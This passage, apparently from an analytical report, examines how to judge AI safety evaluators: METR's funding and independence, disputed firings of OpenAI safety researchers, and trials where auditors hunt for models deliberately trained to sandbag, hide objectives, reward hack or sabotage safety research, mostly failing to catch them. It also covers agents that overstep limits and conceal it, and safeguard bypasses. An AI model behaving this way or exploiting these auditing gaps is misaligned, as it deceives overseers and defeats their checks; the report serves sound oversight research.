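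Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR split off from an organisation funded by the charity Coefficient Giving. The charity's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR mostly cut that tie, but it later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the charity expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR also benefits from the free tokens, which Gyges values at many millions of dollars.

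The remaining objections are about size and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't deny access to its supervisors.

METR's defenders have the stronger case on some points. Gyges doubts that METR has more than a handful of relevant staff, but METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six people from METR now work inside Anthropic. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of a survey about how staff used the models. In November, METR doubted Anthropic's view that its models had not reached an early warning threshold.

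These reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, but they don't rule out a smaller bias in the company's favour. It is probably easier to criticise a company's reasoning than to tell it that its model is dangerous, and in November METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. That conclusion may well have been right, but a lenient evaluator could have reached it too.

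METR largely agrees with its critic about the comparison with bank supervisors. It wrote that the exercise behind the Frontier Risk Report "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, even a fully independent auditor with legal powers would have little to audit against. This is a reason to want better claims as well as better auditors, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

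### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

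The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

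The public accounts don't show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they were talking to a trusted evaluator. It could also use a confidentiality rule to punish candour. Someone independent would have to compare what the researchers sent with the rules that applied at the time.

The dispute may still hurt evaluators even if OpenAI's version is correct, because employees who have heard Korbak's account may become more careful around METR. The terms that OpenAI later agreed with Apollo restrict contact with employees who aren't on an approved list. A rule like this makes clear what employees may do, which might have prevented the dispute, but it also makes it harder for them to raise problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet. An honest evaluator could then wrongly reassure the public because nobody told it what the staff already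 knew.

### Which way would the errors lean?

Evaluators that depend on developers for access will probably lean towards reassurance. If they do, they will miss more real problems and raise fewer false alarms than they would with secure access. But a scorer can't test this by counting known errors, because misses and false alarms may not come to light equally often. Suppose an unbiased evaluator makes ten of each. Incidents expose eight of the misses, but developers act on seven of the false alarms, so nobody learns that those warnings were wrong. The record then shows eight misses and three false alarms, which makes the evaluator look lenient.

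A better test would compare evaluators that assessed the same model under different arrangements, or follow one evaluator as its arrangements change, as the Gujarat researchers did with firms that worked under both systems. If insecure access biases evaluators, those who could lose access should be more reassuring about the same model than those with guaranteed access. The scorer would have to allow for differences in depth of access, because these also affect what each evaluator knows.

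Research on ratings suggests that evaluators should be more lenient the more they stand to lose. An evaluator might be most generous to the developer that provides most of its model access, or in the months before an agreement comes up for renewal. The Gujarat study suggests looking at narrow passes. If an unusual number of models score just below a danger threshold, and independent retests put many of them above it, evaluators have probably been biasing their results in developers' favor.

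Bias could also show up in what an evaluator leaves out. METR wrote a private report for each company in its Frontier Risk exercise before it wrote the public one. A reviewer with access to both could count how many flattering and how many unflattering findings the public report omitted. This comparison might reveal one-sided omissions even if all of an evaluator's public claims were accurate.

An evaluator might also exaggerate danger to match its funders' worries, since many of the charities that fund evaluators do so because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. This pressure and the pressure to go easy on developers could cancel out, leaving a record that looks unbiased overall. Comparing the evaluator's treatment of different developers could still separate the two, because it has the same funders whichever developer it assesses but depends on some developers more than others.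 If it is consistently easier on the ones it most needs, its funders' fears can't explain the difference.

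## Can evaluators be tested on systems whose faults are already known?

Yes, and researchers have already run several small trials. In a known-answer test, the organisers plant a fault in some AI systems but not others, and an evaluator examines them without knowing which are which. The organisers can count hits and false alarms as soon as the evaluator reports, without waiting for an accident or guessing how many failures stayed hidden. Evaluators have done rather badly so far, missing many planted faults and suspecting many sound systems. Their everyday work may be even worse, since medical and forensic laboratories have found that people often take more care when they know they're being tested.

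Testing an evaluator on clean systems as well as faulty ones reveals its false alarms. Suppose it examines ten faulty systems and ten clean ones, and flags eight of the faulty systems and three of the clean ones. Its hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 30%.

### The trials so far

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

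Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when the company later gave AI agents the same challenge, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. Success depended mainly on tools for reading the model's internal states and searching its training data, which an evaluator with only API access doesn't have. But the exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and the human teams couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer.

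The UK AI Security Institute tested for false alarms in its own auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The organisers trained two models to sandbag, which means hiding abilities during a test, and prepared three clean ones, two of which had odd but harmless habits. A team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, which can bring out hidden abilities.

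| Model | Truth | Verdict without training access | Verdict with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Clean | False alarm | Cleared |
| Baobab | Clean | False alarm | False alarm |
| Yew | Clean | False alarm | False alarm |

The team got one model right in the first round and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first round, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Training access helped it correct that mistake, but it also lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. Taylor and colleagues think that with time for more training runs, the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew, though hindsight makes this easier to say.

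These results are weak evidence of how often evaluators miss sandbagging in general, because they come from only one team, which the organisers were trying to beat. In a practice game with simpler models, the team's basic methods mostly worked, although it missed one of the two sandbagging models.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools, with ten guesses per investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best extra tool. Ten guesses is generous, since an evaluator that listed ten possible faults, only one of them real, wouldn't help readers much. AuditBench has no clean models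 either.

In the most recent trial, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five people completed 104 audits of the records of the experiments. They had AI assistance and up to 90 minutes of working time per audit, and gave a probability that each record was sabotaged.

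If a probability of 54% or more counts as a warning, the auditors caught sabotage in 51% of the audits where it was present and raised false alarms in 31% of audits of honest records. Lowering the threshold to 30% raises the hit rate to 82% and the false alarm rate to 73%. The accuracy ratio used for credit ratings would be about 0.18, where 0 is random guessing, and the difference from 0 could be due to chance.

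About half the records were sabotaged, presumably far more than in real research. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of real records were sabotaged and the auditors performed equally well, about one warning in 60 would be correct. A known-answer test can estimate an evaluator's hit and false alarm rates, but a reader also needs to know how common the faults are in real use to judge how likely a warning is to be correct.

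### What laboratories learned from blind tests

Test organisers have long sent medical laboratories samples whose contents the organisers already know. Laboratories know which samples are tests when the test is announced, but in a blind test the samples arrive looking like ordinary work.

The US Centers for Disease Control tried both announced and blind tests. In *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded that laboratories that did well on announced samples sent by post didn't necessarily do well on routine ones. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that drug-testing laboratories were usually 90% to 95% accurate in announced tests. For *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent both kinds of sample to 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The laboratories apparently missed more drugs in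 the blind samples, though the researchers had trouble running the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results.

Laboratories can do better on announced tests without cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, although it would measure a routine sample only once. Anecdotally, some laboratories also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test. An AI evaluator could similarly assign its best people to a test it knows about and give them twice the usual time.

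Announced tests can even rank laboratories in the wrong order. *The implementation of an external quality assurance method for point-of-care tests* compared Tanzanian clinics' scores on prepared samples with a recheck of their routine work. Every clinic scored 100% on the prepared samples in the last three months of the study, but the recheck showed that one had detected only 37.5% of infections. The clinic with the worst average on prepared samples over seven months did well on the recheck. There were few infections, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

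Test providers also have reasons to make their tests too easy. Firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet, usually have error rates of 1% or less on commercial tests. Scurich and Albright (2026) note in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the president of a major test provider acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. AI evaluators might put the same pressure on an organisation that sold tests to them.

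In 2023 that provider ran a much harder test. Examiners compared four bullets with samples from a gun that had fired none of the four. One bullet was easy to rule out, but for the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches and 48% were "inconclusive". Leaving out the inconclusive answers would raise the error rate to 37%. Organisers therefore need to decide in advance how to score an evaluator that says it doesn't know.

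The Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind tests of its firearms examiners all year. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff from outside the firearms section create mock cases, copy the police's usual packaging and often mark the bullets with invisible ink so they can check the answers later. They aim for mock cases to make up about 5% of the section's cases. In 51 mock cases up to June 2021, the examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But 40% of their comparisons were inconclusive, and the rate was 74% when the items came from different guns.

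These examiners made fewer false matches in a blind test than others did in the announced test of 2023. So announced tests don't always give better results. Results also depend on how difficult the cases are and how readily examiners answer "inconclusive". Houston deliberately included difficult cases, so its examiners may reach firm conclusions more often in ordinary work.

The evaluators in all the AI trials knew they were being tested. A blind test of a whole AI model would be hard to arrange, since evaluators assess few models and a fake release would waste weeks of their time. A blind test would be easier with embedded evaluators, who read many records. With the evaluator's and developer's consent, an outsider could add a few altered records to the real ones, deposit a sealed list of them and open it before the evaluator publishes anything. The developer shouldn't choose the alterations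 or see the individual results, or it would learn which faults its evaluator tends to overlook.

### Estimating what two evaluators both missed

Two evaluators can also be tested on a system whose faults nobody knows. They examine it independently, and the overlap between their lists of faults gives an estimate of the total number. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of a later catch have marks.

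Suppose evaluator A finds 20 faults, evaluator B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of the faults that A found, so B probably finds about half of all faults. B's 15 faults would then be about half of the total, which gives an estimate of 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five were missed by both evaluators. The method also gives each evaluator a rough hit rate, about two-thirds for A and half for B.

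This estimate works only if a fault found by one evaluator is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Evaluators who use the same methods tend to find and miss the same faults. Suppose the system has 60 faults, but 30 of them appear only when many agents work together, which neither evaluator tested. If the evaluators found 20 and 15 of the other 30, with 10 in common, the estimate would be 30 instead of 60.

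The sabotage trial gives an idea of how large this error can be, because its organisers planted a known number of faults, 33. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors full credit for identifying a fault and half credit for a partial diagnosis. On average, one auditor earned 21.9% of the available credit, and the better of two auditors' answers on each fault earned 33.9%. Across 33 faults, that is equivalent to each auditor finding 7.2 faults, with 3.3 in common. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of 16 faults, less than half the true number.

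Some of the planted faults were probably much harder for everyone to find than others, and all the auditors had the same two AI-written reports on each record. Both factors would make their findings overlap more. When Shenoy and colleagues pooled all the human audits, 16 of the 33 faults still had not been found, even partially.

The estimate can also be too high. If five of A's 20 faults aren't real and B doesn't report them, the total should be about 22 rather than 30. If A tests only biology and B only cybersecurity, they may have no faults in common, and the formula gives no answer. The overlap can also vary by chance. An overlap of 7 instead of 10 would raise the estimate to 43, and an overlap of 13 would lower it to 23.

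OpenAI's embedded assessors are mostly working on different questions, so their findings can't be compared in this way. A developer would have to give two assessors the same task and keep them from discussing it until both had finished. The two should use different methods. Even then, readers should treat the result as a minimum, provided the reported faults have been confirmed.

### Are planted faults like real ones?

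The main objection to known-answer tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, or different in other ways. Developers usually plant a behaviour with brief, specialised training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas natural faults may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

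Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. The UK AI Security Institute's organisers trained models directly to hide their abilities, as a malicious developer might. Taylor and colleagues think this may have made the models harder to catch than ones that learned to sandbag by accident.

AuditBench shows that test results can depend heavily on how the faults are planted. It planted the same 14 behaviours in four ways. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Some tools that helped with the easier models made the agent do worse on the harder ones. So a known-answer test might not even rank evaluators correctly, let alone predict how many natural faults they will find.

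Organisers also need to check their own answer key. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An evaluator that found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right. Clean models may also have natural faults that the organisers don't know about, and an evaluator that found one would be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm.

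Organisers can reduce these problems by planting each fault in several ways, reporting the results separately and having someone confirm that the faulty models misbehave. They could also use natural faults. Developers fix many problems before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. If developers kept the faulty versions, organisers could mix them with the repaired ones and give them to evaluators who hadn't heard about the fault. This test would be more realistic, but it would cover only faults that somebody had already found, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

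Failing an easy known-answer test is stronger evidence about an evaluator's ability than passing one. An evaluator that can't find a crude planted fault probably can't find a subtle natural one, but an evaluator that finds the planted fault may still miss the natural one.

### Testing automated auditors

Evaluators increasingly use AI agents for part of their work, as METR and Redwood did in the Hugging Face investigation, and these agents need the same tests. In the sabotage trial, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the planted faults, compared with 17% for the human auditors, even though only the human auditors could run experiments. The difference could be due to chance.

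AI agents are easier to test than people because organisers can run them many times and the agents don't remember earlier attempts. Anthropic found that one of its agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Another agent designed tests that distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

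However, an agent may do well because it has seen the answers. Anthropic developed its investigating agent on the same hidden-objective model that it used to test it, so the 42% success rate may overstate the agent's ability. Agents could also learn about published test models during training. Shenoy and colleagues avoided this by using new experiments. Anyone who tests automated auditors regularly will need a supply of unpublished cases.

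Automated auditors can also be too suspicious. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on models with and without hidden quirks. When the instructions forbade a model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a quirk-free model had no quirk. Instead, it mostly reported vague, harmless-sounding goals that could apply to almost any model.

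Human supervision may not correct these mistakes. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 people AI help to look for faults in a shopping assistant. The share of their attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. An evaluator that relies on such tools should take known-answer tests with its staff and software working together as they normally do, because testing each separately wouldn't show how often the staff notice the software's errors.

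## Which scores would suit AI evaluators, and how many reports would they need?

AI evaluators publish too few reports to be scored reliably by counting whole reports. It takes about 140 reports from each evaluator to distinguish one that wrongly reassures 5% of the time from one that does so 15% of the time, and METR's public list has 15. Scorers will learn more if they break reports into narrow claims, count false alarms as well as misses, and use the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting, for claims that give a probability.

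### Warnings and outcomes

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 regions of the eastern United States. His results, given in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, are still a textbook example of how to misjudge a forecaster:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that anyone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Similarly, an AI evaluator that calls every model safe would usually be right if unsafe models are rare.

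Counting only misses has the opposite fault of rewarding people who forecast too many tornadoes. Finley missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes (45%). Someone who forecast a tornado every time would have missed none but raised 2,752 false alarms. In a workshop talk on checking forecasts, Nurmi (2007) warned that forecasters can artificially improve the share of events they catch by forecasting too many, so scorers should also look at false alarms.

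People make the same mistake when they judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares two simulated forecasters with the same information, one who made the best possible use of it and one who always exaggerated by a fixed amount. The exaggerator's average error was about four times as large over all cases, but smaller over the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). If scorers look only at reports that preceded an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the gloomiest evaluator will tend to look best. Professionals still make this mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites recent studies that scored forecasts only when an extreme event had occurred.

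There are also two ways to calculate a miss rate. Finley gave no warning of 45% of tornadoes, but only 23 of his 2,703 all-clears (0.9%) were wrong. Calculating the first figure for AI would require a list of every harm, which nobody has. The second requires a list of every reassuring claim, which a scorer can compile from evaluators' reports. "Miss rate" below therefore means the share of reassuring claims that prove wrong. Compiling even that list takes some work. Glahn (2005) notes that for tornado warnings the fourth number in the table, the count of cases with neither a warning nor a tornado, is unknown.

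### Scoring probabilities

In a table of warnings, a stated risk of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that uses the probabilities themselves. In the modern form of the score, the scorer records each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference and averages the results. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

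If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time gets 0.49 for each of those three and 0.09 for each of the other seven, an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says 5% every time gets 0.9025 and 0.0025, an average of 0.2725.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards evaluators for stating what they believe. If an evaluator believes that an event has probability *b* but states *p*, its expected score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)². The evaluator can change only the second term, which is zero only when *p* equals *b*. Statisticians call scores with this property "proper", and many simpler scores lack it. If the scorer didn't square the differences, an evaluator that believed a risk was 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score, 0.30, for saying there was no risk.

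Calibration needs a separate check. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. But calibration alone is a poor measure of skill, because the forecaster who said 30% every time was perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which events were more likely.

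MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains how to split the Brier score into parts that show the difference. The first part depends only on how often the events happen. The scorer then adds a penalty for poor calibration and subtracts a credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones. The last forecaster in this table said 60% for five of the ten events, including the three that happened, and 5% for the rest:

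| Forecasts | Set by the events | Calibration penalty | Credit for separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 5% | 0.21 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| 60% for five, 5% for five | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.121 |

A forecaster can be more useful than another despite being less well calibrated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each. If one of the five wins, the second forecaster is less well calibrated but has told us much more, and gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

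*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is good at telling which events will happen and which won't can get a good Brier score despite being overconfident. That overconfidence matters to anyone who weighs an evaluator's stated risk against the downsides of delaying a release.

The Brier score also barely penalises evaluators for understating rare risks. If the true risk of a disaster is 1% and an evaluator says 0.1%, its expected score gets worse by less than 1%. The logarithmic score, another proper score, penalises an evaluator according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The same understatement makes the expected logarithmic score 25% worse. An evaluator that says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which is harsh but might discourage evaluators from ruling anything out. Paleka and colleagues recommend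 reporting both scores along with calibration.

### Severity, timing, difficulty and access

Missing a model's ability to help with a bioweapon is worse than missing a minor fault, so scorers will want to weight claims by severity. They must set the weights before they know the outcomes because, as Lerch and colleagues explain, a proper score stops being proper if the weight depends on the outcome. For example, if errors count ten times as much when the disaster occurs, an evaluator that believes the risk is 10% will expect its best score if it reports 53%. If errors count ten times as much whether or not the disaster occurs, it will expect its best score if it reports 10%.

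METR already grades incidents involving AI agents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and what it did to conceal this, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A scale like this can help rank incidents by severity, but it can't determine whether a claim about catastrophe should count as much as five ordinary claims or 500. That is a value judgment, so scorers should publish results under several weights to show readers how much the choice matters.

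Credit for early warning is easier to calculate. Suppose a serious incident happens 100 days after a model's release. One evaluator raises its stated risk from 10% to 90% on day 20, and another makes the same change on day 80. If the scorer averages the Brier score over all 100 days, the first gets 0.17 and the second 0.65. Scorers could also reward evaluators for seeing a risk before their peers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by other people, so someone who repeats the consensus gains nothing. But there are so few AI evaluators that there may be no consensus to compare with. Scorers would also have to decide how much notice is useful, since a developer may need weeks to fix a fault.

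A score means little without a simple baseline. The usual method is to calculate how much lower the evaluator's Brier score is than the baseline's. For example, a score of 0.121 is 42% better than the 0.21 that anyone could get by always predicting the overall frequency. NOAA, the US weather agency, advises against comparing raw Brier scores from different samples, because some events are inherently harder to predict than others.

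The baseline is hard to choose for AI safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found general bypasses in every system it tested. On that evidence, an evaluator with no skill could nearly always be right by predicting a bypass every time. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models withstood every attack the testers tried, so a baseline drawn from older models may already be out of date.

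Some claims are also harder to get right than others. For example, AISI found that the expert time needed to bypass one kind of safeguard rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, adjusts for the difficulty of each question, which it estimates from how all the forecasters did on it. With this adjustment, an evaluator that scores 0.20 on claims where others average 0.25 ranks above one that scores 0.10 where others average 0.08. The adjustment works only if several evaluators judge the same claims.

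Scorers could adjust for differences in access and time by comparing each evaluator with others that worked under similar conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out types of access and levels of assurance that might help define these comparison groups. Suppose evaluators with three days of API access wrongly reassure in 25% of cases, and embedded evaluators in 5%. An API evaluator that wrongly reassures in three of 20 cases has done better than its group's average of five, while an embedded evaluator that does so in two of 20 has done worse than its group's average of one.

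Scorers should publish the adjusted and unadjusted rates together. Someone deciding whether to rely on a report needs the unadjusted rate, since poor access makes a report less reliable no matter how skilled its author is. A government deciding which evaluator deserves better access needs the adjusted rate. But adjustment can give false confidence. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that precise figures for surgeons create an illusion of objectivity, because differences between their patients can affect results even after elaborate adjustment.

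### What 15 reports can show

Suppose each of the 15 reports METR listed between March 2023 and September 2026 made one reassuring claim, the claims were independent, and none had proved wrong. At the 95% confidence level, that record would rule out only miss rates above about 18%, because an evaluator with a true miss rate of 18% would have a 5% chance of making 15 such claims without a miss (0.82^15). If METR's June reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring counts as one miss, the limit rises to about 28%.

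Surgeons face the same problem when they report that nobody has died. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb for more than 30 cases. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged major blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

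Some evaluators will also have perfect records by luck. If ten evaluators each had a true miss rate of 10%, about two would complete 15 reports without a miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people at AI companies still understand research done by AI, tabulates how many audits it takes to see at least one failure. If the failure rate is 5%, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance of seeing one.

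Comparing two evaluators takes many more reports. Statisticians usually want 80% power, meaning that if a real difference exists, they will detect it four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI test results, uses a standard formula for this, which gives the following figures when the chance of a false positive is 5%:

| True miss rates | Reports needed from each evaluator |
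|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 15 |
| 15% and 45% | 35 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 1.7% and 5% | 450 |

At the average pace of METR's list so far, 140 reports would take about 33 years. If two evaluators have only 15 reports each, one with a 15% miss rate has about a 27% chance of having no more misses than one with a 5% rate.

England's National Health Service tried something similar with surgeons when it began publishing their individual death rates in 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) found that a typical bowel cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and that 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. With so few operations, the figures had only about a 20% chance of identifying a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate. Across six types of operation, the system had flagged just one surgeon. The researchers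 concluded that a normal result was not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

Scoring probabilities doesn't remove the problem. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probability of every event with someone whose forecasts are always off by ten percentage points. For events that are close to a coin toss, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of scoring better after 100 events and a 2% chance after 400.

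Scoring evaluators takes more reports when some of their misses stay hidden. If only a third come to light, as the research on former Arthur Andersen clients suggested for corporate misconduct, two observed misses suggest about six in total, though as many as 16 would be consistent with the evidence. An evaluator with no observed misses in 15 reports could still have a true miss rate of up to 54%. True miss rates of 5% and 15% would appear as 1.7% and 5%, so telling two such evaluators apart would take about 450 reports from each. There is no good estimate of the share of misses that comes to light for AI, so these figures only illustrate how much that share matters.

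### Why related reports count for less

These calculations assume that each report is an independent test of the evaluator, but reports on related models often aren't independent, just as the mortgage ratings weren't. If an evaluator uses the same tests on several similar models, one blind spot can make it miss the same problem in all of them. METR's list includes reports on DeepSeek-V3 and on DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. If METR overlooked something in V3, it could easily have overlooked it in R1.

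Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect in tests of AI models. In one reading test, where many questions shared the same passage, accounting for this overlap tripled the margin of error. The test therefore gave only about as much information as one with a ninth of the questions, all independent.

If METR's 15 reports fell into five families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, they would provide as much information as about 7.5 independent reports. The upper limit on the miss rate after a record with no misses would rise from 18% to 33%, and a comparison would need 280 reports instead of 140.

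When claims are related, an evaluator can also rank highly by gambling. Suppose ten claims are all true if a new training method teaches models to hide misconduct and all false if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An evaluator that honestly gives each claim a 50% probability is certain to score 0.25. One that gives each claim 90% will score 0.01 if the claims are true and 0.81 if they are false. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, but it will rank above the honest evaluator half the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

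### Getting more evidence

The most promising remedy is to score many narrow claims in each report. An evaluator could state the chance that a second team will reproduce a fault, that a retest result will fall within a given range, or that attackers will need more than 400 hours to find a bypass. With 20 claims per report and a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same report, about 20 reports would provide as much information as 140 independent claims. If the correlation were 0.3, about 47 reports would be needed.

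A drawback of this remedy is that narrow claims are often about less important things, and these could dominate the overall score. Paleka and colleagues show how this could happen in a set of 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the others scores about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. Scorers should therefore report results on severe risks separately, even if there are few of them.

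Pooling reports from several evaluators also helps. Ten evaluators with 15 reports each would give 150 reports, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the field as a whole is wrong, though the average could hide one very bad evaluator. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* similarly recommends studying mortality mainly by hospital when deaths are rare. Pooling also helped in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used METR's data on 26 AI models to compare ways of predicting which tasks a model would complete. The results for most single models were too uncertain to favour any method, and clear evidence came only from combining all the models.

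A scorer can also use the pooled result to improve the estimate for each evaluator. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people interpreting a record with no failures should use everything else they know. Suppose evaluators in general miss 10% of the time, and the scorer gives that rate the same weight as ten reports. An evaluator with no misses in 15 reports would then get an estimated miss rate of 4% rather than zero, and one with three misses would get 16% rather than 20%. The scorer has to choose the weight, and with only 15 reports that choice substantially affects the estimate.

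Retests usually show whether an evaluator was right sooner than incidents do. They are most useful for comparing two evaluators when both have assessed the same models, because neither benefits from easier cases. If the two tend to go wrong on the same models, with a correlation of 0.3, distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 15% one takes about 100 models instead of 140. Trials with planted faults can add cases, but scorers should keep those results separate from the record of ordinary work.

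Near misses are events in which something went wrong without serious harm. METR's collection of incidents includes public reports, private reports from companies and cheating in its own tests. If near misses contradicted evaluators' reassurances three times as often as actual harm did, a scorer would be comparing one evaluator contradicted 15% of the time with another contradicted 45% of the time, and would need about 35 reports from each. However, an evaluator that is good at predicting cheating in tests may be no better than others at predicting catastrophes.

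### Two evaluators, two rankings

Kestrel and Heron, two invented evaluators, each give probabilities for the same 40 claims. Thirty of the claims are about ordinary faults, such as someone publishing a bypass within six months, and 10 of those come true. The remaining 10 claims are about severe events, such as the model attacking another company's systems, and 2 come true.

Kestrel is good at predicting ordinary faults. It gives a 70% chance to 12 of them, nine of which happen, and 10% to the other 18, one of which happens. It gives every severe event 5%. Heron gives every ordinary fault 30%, but it gives 60% to three severe events, including the two that happen, and 5% to the other seven.

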